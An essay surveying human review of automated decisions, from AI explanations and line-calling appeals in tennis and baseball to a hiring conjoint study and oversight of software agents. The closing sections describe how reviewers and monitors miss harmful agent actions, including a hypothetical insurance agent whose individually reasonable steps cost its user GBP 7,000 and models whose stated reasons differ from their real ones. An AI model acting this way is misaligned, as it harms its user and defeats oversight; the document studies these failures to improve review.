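*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations helped people catch an AI's errors on questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Participants corrected 47.5 per cent of the AI's wrong answers when they saw its explanation, compared with 27.5 per cent when they saw only the answer. They also accepted far more of its right answers. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of the explanation against the text. But a radiologist who reads that a shadow is typical of a rare infection can check that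 claim only if they already know what the infection looks like. Even on the LSAT, participants who saw explanations failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

### Officials also give reasons they did not decide by

People don't always report their own reasoning accurately either. A caseworker may dislike an applicant, decide against him, and then look for a rule that justifies the decision. It would be odd to ban AI for a fault that human caseworkers share. A model's reasons are easier to test in one respect, because a tester can give the model the same file a thousand times with a different surname each time, which isn't possible with a caseworker.

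Courts have also long accepted reasons that they could not fully judge. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) traces this practice in the US to the growth of technical work at federal agencies. Judges could not redo the science, so they increasingly checked whether an agency had kept a record, given reasons and disclosed its information. When they reviewed the substance of a decision, they often asked whether it was plausible rather than correct. During the Supreme Court's deliberations in *Chevron*, a case about air pollution rules, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

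An official's reasons are still useful even if they aren't how she really reached the decision, because they commit the agency. If it refuses one claimant because he can do desk work, the next claimant can ask why it approved someone with the same abilities. A lawyer can question the official at a hearing, and a supervisor can discipline her if she made the reasons up. A model's explanation commits nobody, as when GPT-5.2 dropped its principle about active measures. An agency could adopt the explanation as its own and answer for it, but it would then have to check that the model applies the same reason in other cases.

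Caputo thinks AI could also make government easier to understand. He cites a revision of a US air quality standard that took three years to change one number and came with a 200-page preamble, although the law requires a "concise general statement". AI could put such documents into plainer language, identify the assumptions behind a conclusion, and let courts and the public question a huge record cheaply.

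The same help would be valuable to someone with a refusal letter. An AI could tell her which rule the agency applied, what evidence would answer it and when she has to appeal. She does not need a faithful account of how the AI works for this, because she or an adviser can check its answers against the letter and the rules. The AI can still get a deadline wrong, so the agency should also state the deadline in the letter.

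### Buijsman's case against relying on accuracy alone

Some philosophers think a sufficiently accurate system needs no explanation. They argue that doctors have often used treatments that worked before anyone knew why, and that requiring a simpler model that people can understand might leave some diseases undiagnosed. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) first answers this view by looking at outcomes, the same standard its supporters use.

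As in the medical experiments, people can make poor decisions with an accurate system. Buijsman cites an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Recruiters with an AI that was right 85 per cent of the time did worse, and put in less effort, than those whose AI was right 75 per cent of the time. He thinks good explanations would make checking easier, so people would do more of it. Explanations also help institutions correct mistakes later. A loan applicant who agrees with every fact in her file can still object to how the lender weighed them, but only if she knows how it did so.

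His other argument would hold even if explanations never improved outcomes. People need to know the reasons for decisions so they can plan their lives and speak up for their interests. An applicant who knows that a lender values steady employment can put off changing jobs until after she applies. If she never learns this, the lender has power over her that she can't anticipate or respond to.

Buijsman concedes that current explanation methods seldom help people decide when to rely on an AI. He also accepts that if an opaque system leads to better results in practice, outcomes give no reason to object to it. The second concession matters more as systems improve. If an institution lets a highly capable system decide alone, there is no recruiter to become careless, and much of his first argument no longer applies. The argument about planning and self-advocacy still does, because it never depended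 on the system being wrong.

His solution is to use AI in ways that leave people able to explain the final decision. One tool for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and further tests instead of predicting whether the patient has it. The doctor can then use the test results to explain her diagnosis. At one health insurer, software pays claims that score highly and sends the rest to an employee, who decides without seeing any AI recommendation, so anyone whose claim is denied gets the employee's own reasons.

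The sepsis tool would remain useful even if it were much better than the doctor at choosing tests, because she could still read the results. The insurer's arrangement is less satisfactory. If the software is more accurate than the employee, claimants whose cases go to her get an explanation but also more mistakes. The software still affects these claimants too, because it did not approve their claims for automatic payment, and the employee cannot explain why.

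### Using reasons without being able to judge them

A woman who is refused a loan because her debts supposedly take up 43 per cent of her income can use that figure without knowing how the model works. She can check it against her bank statements, or pay off her credit card and apply again. If the model refuses her at 30 per cent, she has some evidence that debt was not the only reason. If the lender has to stand by its stated reason, she or a regulator can ask why it approved people at 45 per cent. The reason has to be specific for any of this to work, but it need not have been the model's real reason, because the lender can be held to it either way.

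Auditors can change one input at a time and compare the model's decisions with its stated reasons across many cases, as Arcuschin and colleagues did. This can reveal influences that no single explanation shows, and it doesn't require auditors to be better than the model at judging loans.

An explanation helps a reviewer much less when she wants to know whether a prediction or diagnosis is right. If she cannot judge the argument, she has little more to go on than the answer and the system's past accuracy, and a fluent argument may only make her more confident. She can still check some of the factual statements. For example, the explanation might say that the patient has never had surgery when he has a scar on his abdomen. She should then correct the fact and run the case again before overriding the diagnosis, because in Spitzer and colleagues' study with radiologists, GPT-4 sometimes gave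 the right diagnosis with a wrong explanation.

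## Electronic line calling in tennis and baseball: appeals when the machine is more accurate

An appeal usually goes to someone better placed to decide than the first decision-maker, such as a judge with more time or a panel with more evidence. If the first decision-maker is a machine that outperforms everyone available, there may be no such person. This has already happened in professional tennis, where players for years appealed human line judges' calls to a camera system that now makes the calls itself at most big tournaments. Baseball began allowing appeals from a human to a camera system in 2026. Sport is useful for studying appeals because a fast enough camera can show whether a ball landed in or out, and the governing bodies accept that the machine judges this better than people do.

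The All England Club, which runs Wimbledon, insists that its system isn't AI, according to Front Office Sports. The system is a narrow tool, but it does its one task better than any official who might check it, and that is what matters for an appeal.

### How ball tracking works

Hawk-Eye, which makes the best-known system, describes how it works in *Electronic Line Calling Technology* (2016). Up to ten cameras around the court film the ball. Software finds the centre of the ball in each image, combines the images from different cameras to work out the ball's position in three dimensions, and repeats this for every frame to get a path. It then uses the path to calculate which patch of court the ball touched.

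The last step involves some estimation because the cameras may miss the exact moment of the bounce. Cosmos' *Order in the court* explains that at 340 frames a second, a ball travelling at 160 km/h moves more than 12 centimetres between frames. Hawk-Eye reports a mean error of 2.6 millimetres from tests in 2006. The system may therefore miscall a ball that lands within a few millimetres of the line's edge, and nobody on the court could tell.

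Testers needed a better instrument than the human eye to measure errors that small. *Line Calling* (2021), by the International Tennis Federation (ITF), the sport's world governing body, describes the method they used in 2004. They placed a camera about a centimetre above the court, fired balls at the lines and took 2,000 pictures a second. Then they compared their readings, which were uncertain by 0.9 millimetres, with Hawk-Eye's. The camera covered only half a metre of court, which was enough for testing Hawk-Eye but not for officiating a match. Hawk-Eye won approval for reviewing officials' calls in 2005 and for making live calls in 2020.

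### From appealing to the machine to having no appeal

Wimbledon let players challenge line calls from 2007 to 2024, according to TribLive. A line judge called the ball, the player asked for a review, and the tracking result decided the call. The ITF's procedures for officials (2025) allow each player three unsuccessful reviews per set, plus one more in a tie-break, and do not limit successful ones.

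The ITF gives human reviewers much less freedom. The chair umpire, who presides over the match, may overrule a line judge only for a clear mistake, and never on a close call. In terms of the override condition for doctors, this keeps *f* low: the umpire leaves some close errors uncorrected but overturns few correct calls. A player can also appeal to a supervisor about what the rules mean, but never about what happened on the court. The supervisor may know the rules better than the umpire but has usually had a worse view of the ball, or none. So even before tennis used cameras, it mostly reserved appeals for questions that the second decision-maker could answer better.

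The Australian Open replaced its line judges with the tracking system in 2021 and Wimbledon followed in 2025, according to Ubirata Online (2026). The US Open has also switched. BBC Sport's *Wimbledon announces change after line call controversy* (2025) describes Wimbledon's live system as an enhanced version of the one used for players' challenges. The club stopped allowing challenges when it switched, because it had no more accurate way to check a call between points.

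Players lost little accuracy when challenges ended. Challenges had corrected only the errors that someone noticed and chose to contest, whereas every call is now as accurate as a successful challenge used to be. Some players still doubted the calls. Tim Henman, a former British number one, replied that when anyone checks, the player is wrong "100 times out of 100". That is an overstatement, because a system with a mean error of a few millimetres must sometimes be wrong, but a player's impression is poor evidence that a particular call was wrong.

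The French Open still uses line judges, partly because the ball leaves a visible mark on the clay. *Why does the French Open not have electronic line calling?* (The Independent, 2026) describes a set point Casper Ruud had against João Fonseca that year, when a Fonseca forehand seemed to go long. The umpire inspected the mark and ruled the ball in, but Hawk-Eye's display later showed it out. Although the mark is evidence separate from the machine's, it can mislead a reviewer. The ITF's *Electronic Line-Calling Systems* (2026) warns that moving clay particles can disturb others that the ball never touched, making the mark bigger than the real contact, so a ball that landed just out could appear to have touched the line. At clay tournaments that use live electronic calling, umpires are not allowed to check marks unless the system fails.

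### Wimbledon 2025: a game with the tracking off

On 6 July 2025, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was playing Sonay Kartal on Wimbledon's Centre Court. At 4-4 in the first set, Pavlyuchenkova was one point from winning the game when Kartal hit a backhand well beyond the baseline. The electronic line-calling system did not call it out, and an automated voice said "stop" twice. According to Gulf News' *Wimbledon apologises to Pavlyuchenkova and Kartal for line-call error*, Pavlyuchenkova stopped playing, and the umpire, Nico Helwerth, had also seen the ball land out. He paused the match but ordered the point replayed. Pavlyuchenkova lost the point and then the game, but won the match.

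The club found that operators had mistakenly switched off the tracking on part of one side of the court for a whole game. The system missed three calls in that time. Nobody had told Helwerth that the tracking was off, and he made two of the calls himself, according to GB News' *Wimbledon issue apology after astonishing electronic fault as row over line-calling technology*. A live system announces only the balls that are out, so silence can mean either that a ball was in or that the system is off.

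Helwerth had the authority to call the third ball out too, and Pavlyuchenkova criticised him for not using it. The club replied that he had followed the established process. He had no video replay to consult, unlike umpires at the Australian and US Opens. Under the ITF's procedures, a match must stop when live calling fails, and a supervisor can then bring in line judges or have the umpire call every line. But somebody first has to know that the system has failed. Anyone watching the television replay could see that the ball was out, so competence was not the problem. Helwerth needed to know that the system was off and to have a procedure that let him act on what he had seen.

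The club then removed the operators' ability to switch off the tracking by hand. That dealt with one cause of failure, but RNZ (2025) reported that another line-calling error two days later renewed the criticism. In 2026 Wimbledon introduced video reviews on six courts, according to Particle.news' *Wimbledon Adds Video Review for 2026*. Players can use them to contest an umpire's decisions, such as whether a ball bounced twice, but electronic line calls are still final.

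### Errors of judgement and process failures

When a line-calling system misplaces a bounce by two millimetres, it makes an error of judgement, meaning that it worked as intended, on the right information, and still got the answer wrong. Switching off the cameras causes a process failure, in which a system does not run, or runs with the wrong input, settings or person's file. A reviewer who is less accurate than the system will rarely find an error of judgement, because she would have to judge the case better than it did. A layperson can often find a process failure, because that only requires knowing what should have happened.

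At a clay tournament in Rome in May 2025, Nuria Brancaccio appealed when the system made no call on a shot by her opponent, Peyton Stearns. Oddo (2025) reports that the umpire asked over her headset and learned that the system had not tracked the point at all, so the umpire went to look at the mark. Brancaccio only had to prompt someone to check whether the cameras had been working, which did not require her to judge the shot more accurately than the system.

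The ITF checks separately for errors of judgement and process failures. Testers use high-speed cameras to measure errors of judgement. In the top class, a system's average error on any line may not exceed 5 millimetres, and no single error may exceed 10. During tournaments, officials keep a log, mostly of process failures. A system gets 20 points if it and its backup both fail to track a ball, and 10 if an operator has set it up for singles during a doubles match and play has to stop. If a top-class system averages more than two points per match over a tournament, it can receive a "strike", and three unresolved strikes suspend its approval. Only the manufacturer can appeal against these decisions.

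The same distinction applies to a benefits office. Its software might read the file of another claimant with the same surname, miss the second page of a medical report or apply last year's income limit. If the office told the claimant what the software had used, she could discover any of these errors, but not that the software slightly underestimates the effect of back pain when the file is complete. As software gets better at judging, process failures like these will probably make up a larger share of the remaining mistakes, unless offices also get better at preventing them. An appeal in which the official first checks whether the software ran properly on the right file could therefore stay useful even if the official judges disability less accurately than the software.

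But laypeople can't see some process failures. If someone knocks a camera and every recorded bounce shifts by 8 millimetres, no player will notice, which is one reason Hawk-Eye tests the system at each event before the main competition. The teachers in Houston could not have found a mistake in the data behind their scores either, because they had no access to the data.

### Baseball's appeals to the machine

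In baseball, an umpire behind home plate decides whether a pitch that the batter doesn't swing at passed through the strike zone (a strike) or missed it (a ball). In 2026 Major League Baseball (MLB), the top North American league, began letting players appeal these calls to Hawk-Eye, a twelve-camera system with a margin of error of about a sixth of an inch (4 millimetres), according to MLB. The batter, pitcher or catcher has two seconds to challenge. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the umpire was right (Baseball Reference, *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*, 2026).

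Players made 10,557 challenges over the regular season, about four per game, and 5,686 (54 per cent) succeeded, according to the Associated Press's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Catchers won 59 per cent of their challenges, batters 49 per cent and pitchers 40 per cent.

Umpires get about 6 per cent of these calls wrong, according to Fine Day Radio. Among the calls that players challenged, 54 per cent were wrong. By choosing which calls to appeal, players raised *p* in the formula for the value of a second look about ninefold. Since the machine corrects nearly every wrong call it reviews (*h* is close to 1) and overturns hardly any right ones (*f* is close to 0), every two challenges removed about one error on average.

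Most of the umpires' errors still stood. In the first three weeks, players challenged 2.6 per cent of ball and strike calls, according to CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors*. Of those challenges, 54 per cent succeeded, which corrected about 1.4 calls in every 100, or roughly a quarter of the errors. The system would have prevented nearly all of the errors if it had called every pitch. MLB tried that in the minor leagues, but players and fans preferred challenges, according to Michigan Public (2025), so people may value an appeal for reasons other than accuracy.

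Challenges also favour people who are good at spotting mistakes. J.T. Realmuto of Philadelphia won 81 per cent of his challenges, the best rate among catchers who challenged often. By one estimate, Cincinnati gained 16.8 runs from challenges over the season, while Cleveland lost 13.4. In a benefits system, the gap in success between claimants with lawyers and those without could be much larger.

It makes sense to appeal on weaker grounds when more is at stake, so a low success rate doesn't mean that people are appealing frivolously. Up to mid-June, 46.5 per cent of challenges succeeded at the most important moments of games, compared with 53.3 per cent overall. Similarly, a claimant about to lose her home has good reason to appeal even if she will probably lose.

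### Limits of the comparison

Where a ball landed is a physical fact, so the ITF could measure Hawk-Eye's accuracy using a high-speed camera. No camera can show whether a man with a bad back is fit for desk work, which depends partly on how much pain the law expects him to bear. Even when a decision rests on a prediction, the decision can prevent anyone from finding out whether the prediction was right. If a tenant loses her lease because software predicted that she wouldn't pay, she never gets the chance to show that she would have.

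Even a strike depends partly on how it is defined. The rulebook's strike zone is three-dimensional, while the zone umpires call tends to be oval. The machine uses a flat rectangle above the middle of the plate, scaled to the batter's height, and MLB lowered it after minor-league players found it taller than they expected. UmpScorecards' *Automated Balls and Strikes* (2026) calls the new system "a formal redefinition of what a strike is". Once a league defines a strike as what the cameras measure, the cameras are bound to be accurate. This does little harm in baseball, but the Houston school district did something similar when it defined effective teaching by a score.

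Players also have more say over the rules than most people affected by automated decisions. Their careers can depend on these calls, but they chose to compete under the rules. According to MLB, the committee behind baseball's system includes four active players, six owners and an umpire. The owners can outvote the players, but Uber's drivers and Colorado's tenants have no vote when companies choose software. A wrong line call usually loses a player a point or a game, while someone wrongly refused a benefit may fall behind on the rent before anyone corrects the mistake.

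## A hiring experiment: whether people want procedure for its own sake

Baseball's minor-league players and fans preferred a challenge system over fully automated calls, even though challenges correct fewer errors. Job applicants and benefit claimants may want an appeal only because it corrects mistakes, or they may also value it for its own sake. If they do value it for its own sake, that could be a reason to keep it even when the reviewer is less accurate than the machine. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt tried to separate these explanations in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) by asking 1,919 US job seekers which AI hiring systems they would rather face.

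### What a hearing is worth to someone who loses

The theory behind the experiment comes from procedural justice research, which MacCoun reviews in *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (2005). In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker found that people cared a great deal about presenting their side of a dispute, even when somebody else decided it. Thibaut and Walker thought people wanted this "voice" because it improved their chances of winning. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler later argued that people also take a hearing as a sign of their standing. An official who listens politely shows that she regards them as full members of the community, which matters even to people who lose.

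Lind and two colleagues tested this in 1990 with students whose workload an experimenter set. One group had no say. A second group commented on a tentative workload, and the experimenter then moved it towards what they wanted. The experimenter told a third group that his decision was final but that he would welcome their views. He listened and then repeated the decision. The third group thought the procedure was fairer than the first group did, but less fair than the second group did. They also felt they had more control than the first group did, although they had none.

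People have acted on this preference outside the laboratory. In the 1980s New Jersey introduced compulsory, non-binding arbitration for smaller car accident claims, hoping to save court time. Litigants who would otherwise have settled privately used the hearings instead, so private settlements fell from 92 to 45 per cent and cases took longer. In surveys, both plaintiffs and defendants said that telling their side of the story mattered more to them than winning or saving money.

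Thibaut and Walker were partly right, though. In *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014) had 129 students list uses for a cardboard box and promised $5 to the more creative half. Some then explained why their ideas deserved to win, while others wrote about their home town. Those who made their case were about 0.6 standard deviations more confident of winning, even though half the students would lose whatever anyone wrote. Across two experiments, this optimism explained only part of why people liked having a voice.

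### Separating accuracy from procedure

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between pairs of options that differ in several features at once. The researchers set each feature at random, so they can estimate its separate effect by comparing how often people choose options with and without it. Applicants have to weigh a right of appeal against other things they want, whereas nearly everyone would say yes if an ordinary survey asked whether they wanted one.

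Wang and colleagues showed each job seeker eight pairs of hiring systems. In one pair, the AI in System A decided alone and wrongly rejected about 10 per cent of qualified applicants. In System B, the AI made suggestions, a human decided, and the system gave a meaningful explanation, but the error rate was 30 per cent.

The six features were:

- who decides: the AI alone, a human choosing among applicants who pass an AI screen, or a human who receives the AI's suggestions
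- the share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejects: 10, 20 or 30 per cent
- whether applicants get a meaningful explanation
- whether they can opt out, by asking for a human evaluation from the start
- whether they can appeal, by having a human look again after a rejection
- whether the system has an independent bias audit.

The experiment varied accuracy and procedure independently, so the researchers could check whether people valued an appeal more when the system made more mistakes. They should if they want appeals to correct errors. Failing to find a difference would not prove there was none, so before examining the data, the researchers specified that they would treat a difference of up to 5 percentage points as negligible.

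### What the job seekers chose

People chose 57.9 per cent of the systems that offered an appeal and 42.3 per cent of those that did not, a difference of 15.6 percentage points. The table gives the same difference for each feature, and how much it changed as the error rate rose from 10 to 30 per cent.

| Feature | Effect on being chosen (points) | Change as errors rise (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% | 28.5 | – |
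| A human decides (either form) | 27.2 | −4.6 |
| Appeal | 15.6 | +0.1 |
| Opt-out | 12.9 | +0.5 |
| Explanation | 12.8 | +1.0 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 | +1.2 |

Human involvement had the largest effect of any procedural feature, as the researchers had predicted. It affected people's choices about as much as preventing 20 wrongful rejections in every 100 qualified applicants. People slightly preferred a human who received suggestions from the AI to one who saw only the applicants the AI had let through.

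The prediction that people would value procedure more as errors rose failed for every feature. For appeal, opt-out and audit, the change in value was small enough to count as negligible. The change for human involvement did not meet that standard, but its value fell at the highest error rate, where the error-correction theory predicts a rise. That fall was not significant under a second statistical model.

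The researchers also expected appeals and opt-outs to be worth more when a human was already involved, but the support for this is weak. An appeal was worth 2.5 points more, though this difference also lost significance under the second model, and the opt-out was worth no more.

The audit was worth 8.8 points less than an appeal and 6.1 points less than an opt-out, the two forms of individual recourse. New York City's law on hiring software reverses these priorities. It requires a bias audit and a notice telling applicants how to request an alternative process, but its rules do not require employers to offer that process.

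### Whether they valued procedure for itself

The simplest error-correction theory fits the experiment's results badly. Each percentage-point cut in the error rate made people about 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a system. If they expected appeals to rescue half of those wrongly rejected, an appeal would save 5 qualified applicants in 100 at a 10 per cent error rate and be worth about 7 points. At 30 per cent, it would save 15 and be worth about 21 points. In the experiment, an appeal was worth roughly 15 points at both error rates.

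That does not establish that people valued appeals for their own sake. Wang and colleagues suggest that when the employer's system made more mistakes, applicants may have needed an appeal more but trusted it less, and the two effects would cancel out. Or a qualified applicant may have imagined her own rejection, which she would consider a mistake at any error rate.

Respondents may instead have taken a shortcut, giving a system credit for each "Available" in its column without working out how an appeal and an error rate interact. The average payment was 84 pence, at about £10.22 an hour, which implies that a typical respondent spent only around five minutes on the whole survey. Excluding the seven fastest respondents barely changed the main effects, but that check would not reveal a shortcut that most people took.

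The survey also gave no accuracy figure for the human recruiters. An applicant could reasonably guess that a recruiter would do better than software that wrongly rejects one qualified person in ten, and choose the recruiter for that reason. The results therefore don't show what people would choose if they knew the AI was more accurate than the human, which is the choice they would face with a highly capable system.

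Appeals in the survey also involved no waiting or paperwork, and respondents could not reject both systems. The respondents came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid survey participants, so they may not represent job seekers generally. What people say about a system can also differ from what they do. In the survey, 7.8 per cent doubted that employers had the right to use AI in hiring but still intended to apply to employers that used it.

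When people are asked may also matter. MacCoun describes a study in which people preferred procedures that seemed likely to favour them before they knew the outcome, but afterwards judged procedures by how well they had been treated. The hiring experiment asked people only before they knew the outcome, so rejected applicants might care more about a courteous hearing than its results suggest, and successful applicants might hardly think about it.

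### A right to a human decision

Many governments have already endorsed some version of what these job seekers preferred. Shany, in *From digital rights to international human rights*, traces the right to a human decision to a 1978 French law and argues that it is becoming a human right. This right can take the form of a ban on certain machine decisions, a right to opt out of them, or a right to appeal to a person. *The right to human decision*, a 2026 conference paper, points out that all three are difficult in practice because people increasingly decide with AI's help, so it is not always clear what counts as a human decision.

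The law professor Aziz Huq makes the most thorough case against such a right in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He considers several possible justifications and rejects each as a basis for a general right. Accuracy cannot justify it, because machines often make fewer errors than humans on tasks both can do. He also doubts that people have a strong interest in participating personally, since defendants usually speak through lawyers. Software may even protect dignity better, because it would spare a welfare claimant from having a powerful stranger inspect her failings, perhaps for a few minutes and perhaps with dislike.

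Huq takes the worry about power more seriously. Automation makes it easier for a government to act against people, and requiring a human decision slows the government down. But he doubts that individuals, each deciding whether to invoke a right, could do much about an imbalance between citizens and the state. He would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", from a system that is trained on sound data, meets industry standards and respects due process, privacy and equality. He makes an exception for decisions with an ethical element, which he thinks machines cannot make.

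Solove and Matsumi (2024) make the opposing case in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*. They accept that people often decide badly but deny that a machine makes the same decision with fewer mistakes. They argue that it changes the decision by giving more weight to whatever is easy to measure. An employer who wants good colleagues may end up selecting people likely to stay for two years, because its records show how long people stayed. The system could predict this very accurately and still fail to identify good colleagues.

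This is a good reply to Huq's argument from accuracy, and better AI does not fully answer it. A current model can read both reference letters and spreadsheets, so it leaves out less of an applicant's life, but someone still has to choose what it should look for. Solove and Matsumi also say that people often review algorithms poorly, so their argument supports keeping machines out of some decisions more than it supports adding a human check.

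Huq suspects that the wish to deal with a person for its own sake will fade, and that what seems dehumanising now will seem ordinary to the next generation. Cary Coglianese, another law professor, goes further in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* and predicts that people may eventually demand machine decisions. He notes that eBay customers who have used its automated dispute system are more likely to return than those who never had a dispute. People who have waited years for an official's decision might well prefer software too.

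The hiring experiment shows little sign of such a change so far. Three-quarters of the respondents said an AI had evaluated them before. They preferred human involvement by 26.9 points, almost as much as the other respondents, who preferred it by 28.2. Age made no detectable difference. But having software screen a few applications is very different from growing up with machine decisions that work well. Respondents also valued accuracy about as highly as human involvement, so Huq's alternative would give them one of the two things they wanted most.

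### Comfort that costs accuracy

If people like a procedure and it does no harm, that is a reason to offer it. Applicants are better off with a recruiter's second look if it costs little and leaves the error rate unchanged. The choice is harder when review lowers accuracy, as it can when a doctor overrides a better diagnostic system.

Suppose an AI alone would wrongly reject 20 of 1,000 qualified applicants, and giving a recruiter the final say would raise that to 60. All 1,000 would get the procedure most of them prefer, but 40 more would lose a chance at the job without knowing why. According to Huq, something similar happened in Flint, Michigan, in 2018, when the city gave in to public pressure and stopped using software that was very good at locating defective water pipes. The people who took over choosing the pipes found defective ones far less often.

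An opt-out handles this better than a ban, because people who want a human can have one without exposing everyone else to the extra errors. But they can only choose sensibly if the employer tells them how often each process goes wrong. Some would still choose the recruiter, and it would be patronising to call that a mistake, because respect may be worth the risk to them. If most people changed their minds after seeing the error rates, their earlier preference would have been a poor reason to keep the review.

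By the same test, appeals should keep their value to applicants even when the employer says how often they succeed and whether the reviewer can change the result. Lind's experiment suggests that some of that value would survive, since the students knew their comments came too late. But they felt more in control than they were, which is why MacCoun worries that authorities can use a respectful hearing to make people accept a bad outcome. He describes a judge who put on his robe and let a reluctant plaintiff tell her story from the witness chair in an empty courtroom. She then accepted the settlement that the lawyers had already worked out.

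A pleasant but powerless review can also hide mistakes. In a study of 996 people who had lost their jobs, how they felt their employer had treated them during the dismissal was a better predictor of whether they sued than how much they expected to win. An insurance executive once asked MacCoun and a colleague how to make meetings with claimants more formal so that fewer would contest their claims. Anything that reduces complaints without improving decisions makes the rate of challenges a less reliable sign of a faulty system. An employer that keeps human review mainly because applicants like it therefore needs another way to find out when its software is wrong.

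## Software agents: approving long chains of actions

Hiring software produces one result per applicant, which a reviewer can look at. A software agent is an AI system that receives a goal, chooses its own steps and carries them out with tools such as email or a web browser, so one instruction can lead to hundreds of actions. Laws like Colorado's are written for decisions about a person, with an output to explain and a point at which to review it, but an agent's work often has no such point.

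Even a very reliable agent will make mistakes if the chain is long enough. If it gets 99.9 per cent of its steps right and its mistakes are unrelated, about 26 per cent of 300-step tasks will contain at least one mistake. A reviewer then has to find the mistake among hundreds of correct steps. Sometimes no single step is wrong, and the harm comes from how several reasonable steps combine.

### A claim for a flooded kitchen

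Suppose a pipe bursts in a family's kitchen, and the mother tells an agent to handle the insurance claim and settle it quickly. She gives it access to her email and the insurer's website. Over the next week it takes 240 actions, including these:

1. It asks the plumber for a report. The plumber writes that the pipe burst and adds that a nearby seal had been worn for some time.
2. It copies the remark about the seal into its description of the damage.
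3. The insurer's form asks whether the damage was sudden or gradual. The agent selects "gradual", to match the description.
4. The policy covers little gradual damage, so the insurer offers £2,000 towards a £9,000 repair.
5. The agent accepts, because the mother wanted a quick settlement. Acceptance closes the claim.

The mother might well have approved each of these actions if the agent had asked about them one at a time, even though together they cost her £7,000.

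The agent could notify the mother just before it submits the form and again just before it accepts an offer, which is also when review is most useful. It could also tell the insurer that an agent filled in the form, so that the insurer can ask her to confirm an answer that would cost her most of the claim. The explanation she needs is short: the offer is low because the agent described the damage as gradual on the form, and it did so because of a remark about a seal. A log of all 240 actions would contain the same facts, but she would have to connect them herself.

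An appeal is harder to arrange. The insurer can reconsider, but its decision was correct given the form it received. The mother's real complaint is about her own agent, while the GDPR and Colorado's act mainly give people rights against organisations that make decisions about them. She would have to persuade the insurer to reopen a closed claim.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps to show reviewers how an agent's steps connect. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which would have broken the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user had said that an auditor should receive only summary totals, and the agent asked to send the auditor a report. The recipient and file name looked fine, but the agent had built the report from the full invoices.

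Volunteers approved 55 per cent of the harmful requests with an ordinary approval prompt. This fell to 32.5 per cent when they also saw the user's instructions and a full log, and to 24.2 per cent when the screen linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect. The difference between the log and the linked version could be due to chance. Where the harm depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with the log and the same number with the linked version. The median decision took 33 seconds with the linked version and 16 with the ordinary prompt.

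### How developers check coding agents

Programmers already supervise agents every day. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Twelve of the users worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

The developers started checking before the agent did any work. Some set limits, such as a list of things it must never delete, and others kept the default settings. They then planned the task with the agent and split it into small pieces. While it worked, they rarely followed its actions or stopped it, though they could have, and most never chose to look at its reasoning. They talked most about reviewing the finished code.

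That review was difficult as well. There was a lot of code, they had not written it, and whenever the agent fixed one problem it might change something else, so they had to read everything again. One developer still approved every line. Many relied on rules of thumb:

- If the plan looked good, they assumed the agent had followed it.
- If the code passed its tests, they treated it as correct.
- They skimmed the changes and the agent's summary for anything odd.
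- When they were working with something unfamiliar, they trusted the agent.

Relying on tests is the safest of these, because a test can expose a fault in code that the developer doesn't understand, although it finds only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to test for. Relying on the plan is riskier, since an agent may depart from its plan, just as a model's stated reasons may differ from its real ones. Trusting the agent in an area the developer doesn't know well can be sensible if the agent knows more, but then nobody is checking its work. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

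These were expert users at well-resourced companies, and they gave their agents fairly small tasks. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is why the users felt able to skip monitoring. Developers now leave agents running for hours, which makes monitoring more valuable but also more tedious.

A later survey of 107 software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), suggests that people pay less attention to an agent's permission requests with practice. Only 47.7 per cent said they read the requests carefully, 20.6 per cent said they approved them by default, and 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate their own care, so they may review requests less carefully than these figures suggest.

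### What a 97 per cent approval rate shows

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was designed to ask users before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93 per cent of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97 per cent and suggests that many users approve by reflex.

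Reviewers may well approve requests without checking them carefully, but the approval rate doesn't prove it. As with the hypothetical fraud detector, even a careful reviewer would approve most requests if most were harmless.

OpenAI's figures show that a reviewer can approve nearly everything and still catch most dangerous actions. Its coding agent, Codex, can send approval requests to a separate AI reviewer instead of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of 10,000 actions from the company's own use, 720 of which would have interrupted a person for approval. The AI reviewer approved 713 of those, or 99 per cent. In a separate test, it rejected about 90 per cent of artificial cases in which an agent went dangerously beyond its instructions.

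A better test of attention is to plant an error, as the researchers in Pakistan did with doctors. Anthropic tested 1,053 paid testers this way, replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command that would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0 per cent. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have raised the share blocked to 89.6 per cent.

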